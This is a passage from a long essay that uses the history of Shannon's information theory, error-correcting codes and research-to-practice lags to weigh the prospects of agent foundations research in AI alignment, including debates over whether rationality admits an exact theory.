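Correcting errors by repetition is slow. Suppose noise flips 11 per cent of the binary digits, or bits, sent down a line. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, 3.4 per cent of the decoded bits are still wrong. Getting below one error in a million takes 25 copies of each bit. Engineers assumed that the error rate could approach zero only if the transmission speed did too.

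Two engineers in the Bell telephone system had already worked out part of a theory. In 1924 Harry Nyquist showed that a telegraph's speed is proportional to the number of signals it sends per second times the logarithm of the number of current levels it can use. Going from two levels to four doubles the speed, because each signal then carries as much as two did before. In 1928 Ralph Hartley measured the information in a message of n symbols from an alphabet of size s as n log s, so a 20-letter telegram contains twice as much as a 10-letter one. He argued that engineers should ignore what messages mean, since the line would have to carry the signals accurately even if they were chosen by a ball rolling at random into one of three pockets.

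Neither formula allowed for noise, or for some symbols being more likely than others. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, recalls that the field had useful special cases but nobody could unify them. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong had reduced noise by spreading a radio signal over a wider band of frequencies. In 1939 Homer Dudley described a device that sent speech over a narrower band than the speech itself occupies. Nobody knew how much further engineers could take either idea.

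### Entropy

Shannon's measure, entropy, is the average uncertainty about what a source will produce next. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has about 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because the result is certain.

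Entropy determines how far a sender can compress a message. Suppose a source produces A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A code that gives every letter the same length needs 2 bits per letter. Shannon's code uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, which averages 1.75 bits. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits per letter, and Shannon proved that no code that preserves every message can average less than the entropy.

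He also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, his formula is the only one that meets three conditions. Entropy must vary continuously with the probabilities, rise with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when a choice is split into two steps, with each step weighted by how often it occurs. But he called this theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and wrote that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications. Savage, by contrast, had little to offer a statistician who did not find his axioms convincing.

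### Capacity and the coding theorem

Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 random bits a second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. To measure how much information gets through, he subtracted the entropy that remains about each transmitted bit once the receiver has seen the result. At a 1 per cent error rate this is 0.081 bits, so the line transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting only the wrong bits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. If noise flipped half the bits, that method would give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

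Channel capacity is the largest value of this difference that a sender can achieve by varying how often it uses each symbol. For a channel that flips 11 per cent of its bits at random, the best choice is to use 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is then

1 − (0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89)) = 1 − (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.5 bits per use.

Capacity matters because, by the coding theorem, some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below it, and no code can at any rate above it. Above capacity, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least as large as the rate's excess over capacity. On the 11 per cent channel, slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit are therefore enough, whereas repetition needs 25 to reach one error in a million. Such efficient codes need long blocks, which cause delay and are hard to decode.

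Shannon found that a channel with a bandwidth of W hertz, signal power P and random electrical noise of power N has a capacity of W log₂(1 + P/N) bits a second. A telephone line has a bandwidth of about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the line can carry at most 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 30,000 bits a second. Doubling the signal power adds only about 3,000 bits a second.

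### A proof without a code

The 11 per cent channel also shows why the theorem is true. In a long block of n bits, noise almost always flips close to 0.11n of them, so each transmitted block can turn into roughly 2^(0.5n) different received blocks. Since only 2ⁿ blocks exist, at most about 2^(0.5n) of them can stand for messages without their likely corruptions overlapping. Choosing among that many messages conveys 0.5n bits, or half a bit per transmitted bit, which matches the capacity.

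Shannon showed that codes can come close to this limit by assigning blocks to messages at random. Suppose there are 2^(0.4n) messages. When a block arrives, about 2^(0.5n) transmitted blocks could plausibly have produced it. The chance that one of these is assigned to a wrong message is about 2^(0.4n) × 2^(0.5n) / 2ⁿ, or 2^(−0.1n), which halves with every ten bits added to the block. This chance is an average over all possible codes, so at least one code must do as well.

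Shannon admitted that the proof had "some of the deficiencies" of pure existence proofs, the kind Brouwer rejected. He knew of no explicit series of codes that approached the limit, except in trivial and special cases. One special case was his colleague Richard Hamming's code for an artificial channel that flips at most one bit in each block of seven, with all eight possibilities equally likely. Identifying which possibility occurred takes three bits, and the code uses the other four for the message, which is exactly the channel's capacity.

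The theorem was useful even without a practical code, because engineers learned that they did not have to trade speed for accuracy. Robert Fano, an early information theorist at MIT, told Guizzo that the idea of completely eliminating the effects of noise had been "unthinkable". The proof also showed that good codes are common. If the average error rate of random codes is one in a million, at most one code in a thousand can have an error rate above one in a thousand. The difficulty was in decoding, because a receiver cannot compare each block with 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages. According to *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), coding theory began as an attempt to make Shannon's promise practical, though engineers took until the 1990s to get very close to capacity.

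Engineers could measure how far their designs were from Shannon's limit. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the standard measure, the "gap to capacity", which compares the signal-to-noise ratio a design needs with the least that any design could need. Without coding, keeping errors to one bit in 100,000 takes about six times as much power as Shannon's limit requires at the same rate. One early Hamming code reduced the energy needed per bit by about a fifth, and a code by Marcel Golay reduced it by about two fifths. The remaining gap showed that much larger improvements were possible.

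Pierce, Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs, is more reserved about the theory's early practical value. He and others had hoped to get designs by "turning a mathematical crank", but this usually failed on serious problems. Hamming had developed his codes because relay computers made errors, not because of information theory. Pierce thought engineers had gained wisdom about what was possible, and they stopped inventing schemes as hopeless as perpetual motion machines.

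Even so, the paper did well on all four outcomes. Shannon achieved his goal of a general theory that covered noise and the statistics of messages, and engineers changed what they aimed for. They could also now distinguish removing useless repetition from adding useful repetition. A by-product came in 1949, when Shannon used the same measures to work out how much text a codebreaker needs to decipher a message.

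### Possible reasons for the success

Shannon was working on a problem that engineers already had. His colleagues were comparing new ways of turning speech into pulses and lacked a common standard. But nobody assigned him the theory. Guizzo reports that he developed it largely alone, sometimes at home at night, starting from Hartley's paper. The other cases suggest that a practical origin helps a theory become useful but is not decisive. Wald's sequential test began with a navy captain's complaint and was useful at once. The Air Force's problems were just as real, yet game theory did little to solve them. Turing's definition of computation, by contrast, answered a question from pure logic.

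Whether people could measure a theory's inputs distinguishes the cases better. Engineers can measure a line's bandwidth, signal power and noise, but nuclear strategists could not measure how much worse a war was than backing down. The probabilities in Shannon's model of a source are harder to find, and Pierce thought that for English text they do not exist in any precise sense. Engineers could work with estimates of them, because a channel's capacity does not depend on what people send through it. Usable inputs do not ensure a useful result, however, since learning theorists could estimate a network's VC dimension and still get a guarantee that ruled nothing out.

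Another possible reason is that Shannon, like Hartley, left out meaning, which did no harm because a telephone company has to carry whatever its customers say. Other theorists left out something their task depended on. Learning theorists ignored the distribution of the data, which turned out to partly explain why networks can learn from photographs. Hayes left out how programs would use their knowledge. Even Shannon had to consider the receiver when he turned to speech and pictures. No channel can reproduce a continuous signal perfectly, so the designer must know which errors listeners and viewers will tolerate. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a recent theory that, unlike Shannon's, also covers what receivers can deduce from a message.

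Shannon's limit may have been the greatest help to engineers, because they could express it in units they already used and get credit for partial progress. They could also calculate from his formula how much improvement was left. Gödel's second theorem also sets a limit, but a system either proves its own consistency or does not. Nobody can calculate how far a given program falls short of AIXI. Machine-learning engineers can score a network on held-out data, but they can't tell from a score of 90 per cent whether 95 is possible.

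These explanations were all made in hindsight, and one success is not enough to determine which of them mattered most. Still, the comparison suggests that a definition is more likely to help if people can measure its inputs and if it leaves out only what their task doesn't require.

### "The Bandwagon"

Researchers in other fields soon wanted to use the theory. In 1955 the chairman of the information theorists' professional group asked in its newsletter whether its members should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in 1956 with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the subject had been "sold, if not oversold", and that its results were aimed in a specific direction that might not be relevant to the social sciences. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful there, but only after a "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental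 verification", not just by renaming old ideas. *TMI*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, quotes the editorial at length.

Some of the early work deserved the warning. Scientists calculated that the eye had a capacity of about 4 million bits a second. Pierce objected that nature has already fixed the code in such a system, and that nobody knows the details of the source or destination. He described much of the work in psychology as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" in a 1961 book, quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016).

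Psychologists did find at least one regularity. When people pressed buttons in response to lights, their reaction time rose from 0.35 seconds for one bit of information to 0.5 for two and 0.65 for three. But Guizzo concludes that information theory had no major impact on the fields that adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s, and quotes Shannon's colleague David Slepian as saying that mostly "only mirages were seen". Biologists and linguists have since found narrower uses for entropy.

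Language turned out to be a larger exception. Shannon had produced imitation English by choosing each word with a probability that depended on the word before. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that such processes could not generate the grammar of a language, and linguists lost interest. Language models now write fluently by choosing each word, or part of a word, with a probability that depends on thousands of earlier ones. Engineers train them to reduce a quantity closely related to Shannon's entropy. The models' success depends on Shannon's measure, but also on neural networks and computing power that he did not have.

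### What formal agency theory has now

Companies that build AI agents now need to know whether an agent will behave as intended in situations nobody has tested. Defenders of agent foundations can point out that Soares and Fallenstein asked this in 2014. Sceptics can reply that these companies mostly look for the answer through experiments and have not asked for a theory of ideal agents. *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the field, recommends concentrating on the confusions that matter for safety. It suggests, for example, that a theory of communication and concepts might help people interpret what AI systems have learned.

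Measurement is a harder problem for the defenders, because no instrument can measure an agent's goals. *The Telephone Theorem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, tries to make progress by using Shannon's quantities to study information that passes through many layers, such as the air between a toaster and a distant sensor. Only quantities that every layer preserves perfectly carry information over long distances, because everything else is eventually lost. If different agents therefore describe distant things using the same few quantities, researchers might know what to look for inside a neural network. But the theorem describes the limit of a very long chain of layers, and finding an agent's concepts would still not reveal its goals.

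Sceptics also have a strong argument that alignment researchers cannot leave out the content of goals as Shannon left out the content of messages. A telephone line does its job if it carries a message accurately, whatever the message is, but alignment researchers fear an agent that efficiently pursues the wrong goal. Defenders can answer that some questions about agents do not depend on what their goals are. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, arises whether an agent is controlling a water tank or making diamonds.

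Alignment theory also has nothing like channel capacity. Löb's theorem and the result about gates for self-improvement rule out certain perfect designs, but they don't include a scale for rating imperfect ones. Communication engineers had no such scale in 1947 either, but they did have Nyquist's formula, which, according to Nautilus, he had used to recommend more current levels for telegraphs. Shannon found the relation between quantities that engineers could already measure, whereas researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the quantities.

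## The delay between a theory and its use

Even if researchers find the right quantities for a theory of agents, engineers may take years to use them. Here, the delay runs from the publication of a theoretical result to either its first use, when a product or technical standard first relies on it, or its wide use, when most practitioners do. After Shannon published his coding theorem, engineers needed about 45 years to build codes that came close to his limit.

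### Error-correcting codes after 1948

Richard Hamming published his family of codes in 1950. In the seven-bit version, the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 are checks on the message bits. The sender chooses bit 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of ones. The sender chooses bit 2 in the same way for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If noise flips bit 6, the checks for bits 2 and 4 fail. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the bit the receiver should flip back.

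"Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes" (Hamming, 1950) described a seven-bit code that lets a simple circuit correct any single wrong bit. IBM's Stretch computer, delivered in 1961, protected its memory with a longer code of the same type. Spare bits and circuits were expensive in the 1950s, and a designer had to need the reliability badly enough to pay for them, so the eleven-year delay had little to do with the mathematics.

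For the next two decades most coding theorists worked on algebraic codes like Hamming's. Costello and Forney note that most textbooks of the period covered nothing else. The theorists mainly tried to increase a code's minimum distance, the smallest number of positions in which two of its blocks differ. If that distance is 7, a receiver can correct any three errors in a block, because the damaged block is still closer to the original than to any other block in the code.

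A code's minimum distance gives a worst-case guarantee of how many errors it can correct, and pursuing that guarantee led researchers away from Shannon's limit. Consider long random codes in which half the bits carry the message. Their minimum distance is typically about 11 per cent of the block length, so they are guaranteed to correct errors in only 5.5 per cent of the bits. Yet they can correct nearly all patterns of errors in up to 11 per cent, because the patterns that cause confusion are rare. Many decoders also rounded each incoming signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, which discarded information about how clear the signal was. According to Costello and Forney, this rounding generally loses 2 to 3 decibels, so the sender needs 60 to 100 per cent more power.

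Robert Gallager's 1960 MIT doctoral thesis introduced low-density parity-check codes, which use many checks that each cover only a few bits. Suppose a block has 1,000 bits, each check covers six of them, and each bit belongs to three checks. The decoder starts with the probability that each bit is a 1, given the signal it received. Each check requires an even number of ones, so the decoder can estimate each of its six bits from the other five. It combines these estimates with the original signal and repeats the process until every check is satisfied. Each round takes about 3,000 estimates, whereas an exhaustive search would compare the received block with 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages.

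Gallager wanted to simplify decoding, but MIT News reports that his method was still too complicated for 1960s technology. Richardson and Urbanke (2003) write that researchers largely ignored his codes until 1993.

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which they had found largely by experiment. The sender encodes the message twice with simple codes, the second time with the bits in a scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns, each starting from the other's latest estimates. The method needed less than 20% more power than the minimum set by Shannon's limit. By about 2000 the standards for deep-space missions and third-generation mobile phones included turbo codes.

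Theorists trying to explain why turbo codes worked so well returned to Gallager's codes. *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) tested them and found that they came almost as close to the Shannon limit as turbo codes did. *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* (MacKay, 1999) proved that such codes can reach the limit with ideal decoding. In 2003, 43 years after Gallager's thesis, the designers of a satellite television standard chose codes of his type. Slow hardware explains only part of that delay. Turbo decoders need a comparable amount of computation, and they went from publication to standards in about seven years, so chips were probably good enough for Gallager's method some time before anyone returned to it.

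Erdal Arıkan's polar codes (2009) were the first codes with both an explicit, efficient construction and a proof that they reach capacity on a broad class of channels. Suppose a channel loses half the bits sent through it, and the receiver knows which ones are missing. The sender has two bits, A and B, and transmits B and a third bit that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match.

1. The receiver works out A first. It needs both transmitted bits to do so, and therefore fails three times in four.
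2. Once it has A, it can get B from either transmitted bit, and fails only one time in four.

The sender has turned two equal channels into a bad one and a good one, with the same average loss. Repeating the trick gives four channels with losses of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After ten rounds, most of the 1,024 channels are either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The sender puts the message into the good ones, about half of them all, and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows.

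By 2018 the designers of the 5G mobile standard had adopted polar codes for control messages. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) describes the work this took. Arıkan's decoder was mediocre at practical block lengths, so engineers modified it to keep several candidate messages, typically eight in the 5G tests, and use a checksum to help pick one. His block lengths also had to be powers of two, while 5G needed many different lengths. The set of good channels varies with the noise and the block length, but a phone has no time to recalculate it for every message. New theory and intensive simulation eventually produced a single ranking of 1,024 channels that serves for all conditions.

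*Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) points out that Arıkan's theorem applies as blocks grow ever longer and guarantees nothing at a fixed length. 5G, however, uses polar codes for short messages. The proof drew engineers' attention to the codes but was not enough to make them usable.

| Code | Published | Early use | Lag in years | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1950 | 1961, computer memory | 11 | Expensive circuits |
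| Gallager | 1960 | 2003, satellite television | 43 | Slow hardware, then neglect |
| Turbo | 1993 | about 2000, mobile phones | 7 | Chip design and standard-setting |
| Polar | 2009 | 2018, 5G control messages | 9 | Poor performance on short blocks, standard-setting |

The lag for polar codes is nine years if measured from Arıkan's work and 70 years if measured from Shannon's. Anyone who quotes a lag for "theory" in general also has to choose a starting point, and two American government agencies chose differently in the 1960s.

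### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from its research spending. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes how teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, with their predecessors. The teams looked for new science or technology that explained each improvement, then traced it back to "events", meaning an idea together with the first work to test it. They found 710 events, all after the Second World War.

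Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research without an application in view. Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some undirected work took 20 years or more.

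Scientists objected loudly to Hindsight. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report in Physics Today, also reported that federal officials thought the study had little direct bearing on whether basic research in general is useful. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, then sponsored its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules. The investigators went back as far as the 1850s, and for ferrites they started with crystal chemistry in 1895. They classed about 70 per cent of the events they traced as research with no practical mission, 20 per cent as research with one, and 10 per cent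 as development.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back events are counted. Of every 100 events in the TRACES data, 70 were research without a mission, 20 were research with one, and ten were development. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the research without a mission was already complete, compared with 38 per cent of the research with one. A 20-year window would therefore keep 21 of the 70 events without a mission and about 12 of the 20 with one. If it kept all ten development events, the share without a mission would fall from 70 per cent to just under half.

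The window alone cannot bring that share down to 0.3 per cent. Hindsight also counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so it gave no credit to Newton's laws, which a missile and its predecessor both depend on. The two studies examined different inventions, and each TRACES team decided for itself which research had a practical mission. Both studies gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, one of Hindsight's few events from basic science, counted no more than any other event. Each agency also had a budgetary interest in the result it got.

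The same problem would arise with error-correcting codes. An investigator who traced the research behind a 2003 satellite receiver back 20 years would find turbo codes and the work of MacKay and Neal, but miss the earlier work of Gallager and Shannon.

Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it reached engineers mainly through textbooks, university courses and "well-established, clearly expressed general theory". This is encouraging for foundational programs, but only for those that reach a settled theory. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also lists information and filter theory among four bodies of scientific work that many of the weapons relied on. Most of the research behind those four was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers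 back. Shannon at Bell Labs fits that description well.

Later researchers replaced expert judgement with citations. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked millions of American patents to scientific papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. They could trace 61 per cent of patents back to an earlier paper. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, they could trace 80 per cent forward to a later patent. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. Krieger (2024) used the same measure in *Standing on the shoulders of science* and found that patents closer to science tend to be worth more to their owners.

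These counts avoid Hindsight's 20-year window, but they measure citation steps, not years, and a citation is a poor sign of use. Inventors cite papers they did not need, and they seldom cite what they learned as students, such as calculus. For a mathematical theory, the missing citations are probably the larger error, so mathematics may be closer to practice than its citation distance suggests.

### Too late for advanced AI?

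Critics of agent foundations can accept that theory eventually becomes useful and still cite these lags against it. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A theorem published in December 2026 would have to come into use within 15 months to be ready by then. It would come into use in late 2035 if it had the nine-year lag of polar codes or of Hindsight's directed research. Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start agent foundations research, has said that too little time remains for it to have much effect.

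David Manheim, who worked with Rice to sort the arguments for this kind of research, considers that conclusion premature. He points out that many machine learning safety researchers are studying problems that foundational work identified years earlier. On this view, a theory's concepts can help long before anyone applies its theorems, as Shannon's did. The reply is strong for work that has already produced such concepts, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to begin a new line of research today, because new concepts also take time to find and spread.

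Manheim also argues that the deadline may be later than it looks. Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain, and methods that are good enough for the first highly capable systems may fail for much more intelligent ones. Regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep AI safe until those systems arrive, for a decade or two if things go well, and theory could be ready by then. This depends on governments and companies slowing down, but the company that set the March 2028 target wants to go faster.

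### What AI speeds up

The other reply is that the historical lags no longer apply, because AI can do the mathematics. The pace has changed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

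These gains speed up proof, so they shorten only the part of a lag spent waiting for one. A fast prover in 1949 might have found something like polar codes, because Shannon had already defined capacity and anyone could state what a good code had to do. It would not have removed the delay in using Gallager's codes, which needed faster chips.

In agent foundations, the slow part has mostly been finding the right definitions. People had already posed all of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, but nobody can yet state the central problems of the 2014 agenda precisely enough for Lean to check a solution. Lean can check that a theorem about trust follows from a definition of trust, but not that the definition captures what people need from an AI system. Physicists had spent decades agreeing on what Yang–Mills theory was, so the committee could tell that the first formal theorem was too weak, but researchers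 on agency have no comparable agreement.

Faster proof should still help with definitions, because researchers could discard bad ones sooner. Suppose somebody proposes a new condition under which an agent may trust its successors. A model could search for an agent that meets the condition but, as in the procrastination paradox, never presses the button. Researchers might then find in an afternoon a flaw that would once have taken months. They would still have to recognise it as a flaw and think of something better. An automated researcher might eventually do that too, but people would then be relying on the judgement of the kind of system the theory was supposed to help them trust.

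Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work, though he also mentioned the alternative of letting AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

AI companies may adopt theory unusually quickly, since they can change how they train a model without waiting for new chips or an international standard. Engineers applied the maximal update parametrisation to a large language model within about a year of its publication. But that method measurably reduced the computing power they needed. Applying a theory that made systems safer might cost money and show no benefit until something went wrong, so a company would have less reason to hurry.

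AI also speeds up research on AI capabilities, which is what makes the theory urgent. Manheim expects capable models to help with mathematical safety research, but doubts they will help it more than they help capabilities research. Suppose the theory would have taken ten years to develop and dangerous systems five. If AI doubles the speed of both, the theory takes five years and dangerous systems take two and a half, so the theory still comes too late.

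## Whether the cases are a fair sample and whether agency resembles them

Every argument from precedent, for or against agent foundations, assumes that the past cases are a fair sample of foundational programs and that agency is similar enough to what those programs studied for their record to be informative.

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely a new case is to succeed. A selection effect distorts that estimate when a case's outcome affects whether it gets into the set.

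### Forgotten failures

In *Agent foundations*, the alignment researcher Alex Altair (2025) described work that uses mathematics to study something real without needing experiments, and compared it to the theory of computation. An anonymous critic objected in the comments that people hear only about the mathematics that later proved useful. The critic expected that the vast majority of pure mathematics would never have a practical use.

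Suppose mathematicians start 100 foundational programs and ten change practice. Historians write about nine of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures. Someone who reads the histories finds 18 programs, half of them successful, although the true success rate is one in ten.

Another commenter, aysja, accepted that there was a selection effect but pointed out that people forget most experiments too, and nobody concludes that experiments are a bad method. aysja also argued that base rates leave out how valuable the successes are. aysja credited philosophical or mathematical thinking with a very large share of scientific progress and listed ideas that came from it, such as Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory. The critic replied that the theories on the list succeeded only because scientists then tested them. That is true of relativity, but Shannon's coding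 theorem needed a proof rather than an experiment, and engineers only had to measure whether their channels met its assumptions.

The seven main historical cases are not a random sample either. All are famous, and Hilbert's program is famous partly because of how it failed. Here is how they did on the four outcomes.

| Program | Stated goal | Change in practice | By-products | Clearer concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
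| Hilbert's program | No | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Game theory in nuclear strategy | No | Little | Yes | Partly |
| Decision-theoretic statistics | No | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Logic-based AI | No | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical learning theory | Partly | Partly | Few | Partly |
| Axiomatic quantum field theory | Partly | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Information theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The verdict on statistics is based on Savage's goal of justifying existing methods, but Wald did get a general theory, so someone else might write "partly". Support vector machines don't count as a by-product of learning theory, because the field's founders wanted new algorithms.

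If only a plain "yes" counts, one of the seven programs achieved its stated goal, one changed practice, five made concepts clearer and six had useful by-products. If "partly" also counts, three achieved their goals, two changed practice and all seven made concepts clearer. So a critic who counts stated goals and a defender who counts clearer concepts can both describe the same history accurately. By-products are common, but nobody can rely on an accidental result to make AI safe. For example, Lisp outlived the advice taker but didn't give any program common sense.

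The rate also depends on which cases are included. A defender could add Kolmogorov's axioms and the definition of computation, which both achieved their goals. The share of programs that met their stated goals would then rise from one in seven to three in nine. A critic could object that computation is already in the table as a by-product of Hilbert's program, and add two programs that few people remember. In 1937 the biologist Joseph Woodger published axioms for parts of biology in the notation of *Principia Mathematica*. In 1940 the psychologist Clark Hull and his colleagues used formal postulates to derive theorems about how people memorise lists of syllables. Neither system has much influence today. If these two are added instead of the defender's, the rate is one in nine.

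Even if the seven cases were a random sample, they would be too few to estimate the success rate precisely. One success in seven is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. Hilbert, von Neumann and Shannon were also among the best mathematicians of the century, so their programs may have done better than a typical one would.

### When a long shot is worth funding

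Suppose a funder thinks a working theory of agency would be worth 100 units of safety, and that $10 million buys a 5 per cent chance of finding one. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. If spending the same money on experiments with current models reliably produces 3 units, the funder should fund the work on the theory, even though it will probably fail. A second $10 million might raise the chance only from 5 to 7 per cent, because the best researchers already have funding. That adds 2 units, so the second grant should go to experiments. Dewey's position has the same structure, since it combines a 10 per cent chance of significant help with support for research on about the existing scale.

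The answer depends heavily on valuing the theory at 100 units. If it were worth only 50, the first grant would buy 2.5 units and the experiments would be the better choice. We can't get this value from any reference class, and selection effects probably inflate it, because people think of Shannon and Turing when they imagine success.

The critic's point about experiments also applies here. A team that can't detect failure will spend the whole $10 million. If a team can tell after spending $2 million that its approach is failing, an attempt costs 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = $2.4 million on average, so the funder can pay for about four attempts with the same money.

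### Momentum and fitness

Even a perfect sample would be little use if agency can't have an exact theory. In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher sceptical of agent foundations, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the entire organism and its environment. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in a desert.

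Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning is like momentum. People who hold this view find it natural to expect an ideal decision theory, or an objectively correct degree of belief for any given evidence. Ngo doubted it largely because intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. He didn't accept AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple description of biology.

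Demski answered that he, too, thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that this was no reason to give up on theory. Biologists can't read fitness off an animal's anatomy, but they do have a theory of evolution, and they have built on it. One example is William Hamilton's rule for when natural selection favours helping a relative:

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is ½. If a squirrel loses one offspring by giving an alarm call but saves three of its sister's, selection favours calling, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1.

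Another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, argued that Ngo was asking for a simple theory of the wrong thing. Planetary physics can describe which shapes of continent are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a theory of agents would describe the range of possible minds, not the quirks of the human brain. Ngo replied that a theory that general might produce only conclusions like "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which would not help make AI safe.

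Ngo later restated the disagreement as one about limiting cases. Einstein learned a good deal by imagining motion at close to the speed of light. Ngo was not sure that imagining organisms with arbitrarily many offspring would have helped anyone discover evolution, and he doubted that "perfect fitness" even makes sense. If perfect rationality is similar, studying it may reveal little about the machines people actually build. Demski partly agreed, but said that MIRI had inherited the ideal from older theories and was trying to break it down. Logical induction, for example, describes a reasoner with limited resources that improves its beliefs over time, though he conceded that the method still needs massive computing power. The restatement is the better version of Ngo's objection, because an inexact concept can still support exact results, as in Hamilton's rule, but rigour does not help if the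 ideal is incoherent.

### One scale or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar division across the whole field. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to an environment, with no common scale. A desert ant, for instance, finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked, but navigating by landmarks works much better in a forest full of obstacles.

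Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its expected scores across environments. Suppose the ant's method scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while the landmark method scores 0.3 and 0.8. The ant's method wins by 0.74 to 0.40 if the desert has 80 per cent of the weight, but loses by 0.26 to 0.70 if the forest does. Pluralists deny that any weighting is the right one. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and differ only in how they solve it.

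Pluralism would rule out a universal ranking of agents, but not every theorem about them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, in any environment, and doesn't rank agents.

### Building on an imprecise theory

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated Demski, thought a theory's precision was what mattered. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can count on getting the sum without thinking about how the machine adds. Each layer is so reliable that programmers can stack many of them to build a search engine. An imprecise theory supports conclusions only one step away, such as the advice not to overuse antibiotics, which follows from natural selection. Shah thought MIRI's theories had too many steps to cover, since they would have to guide machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AI.

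Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that designers can tolerate errors if they know how large the errors are. Transistors sometimes fail, yet computers work. Shannon's theorem is a stronger example. It shows that almost perfect communication is possible over a channel that gets 11 per cent of its bits wrong, provided the sender knows the error rate. Shah doubted that a theory of agency would provide useful error estimates, and noted that the theory of deep learning mostly lacked them.

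Shah uses "precision" to mean accurate prediction rather than rigour, so quantum field theory passes his test and AIXI fails it. Demski answered that safety may not require this kind of precision. People who design secure computer systems look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't usually try to model attackers exactly. Kosoy also pointed to cryptography, which once seemed too messy for theory and now depends on it.

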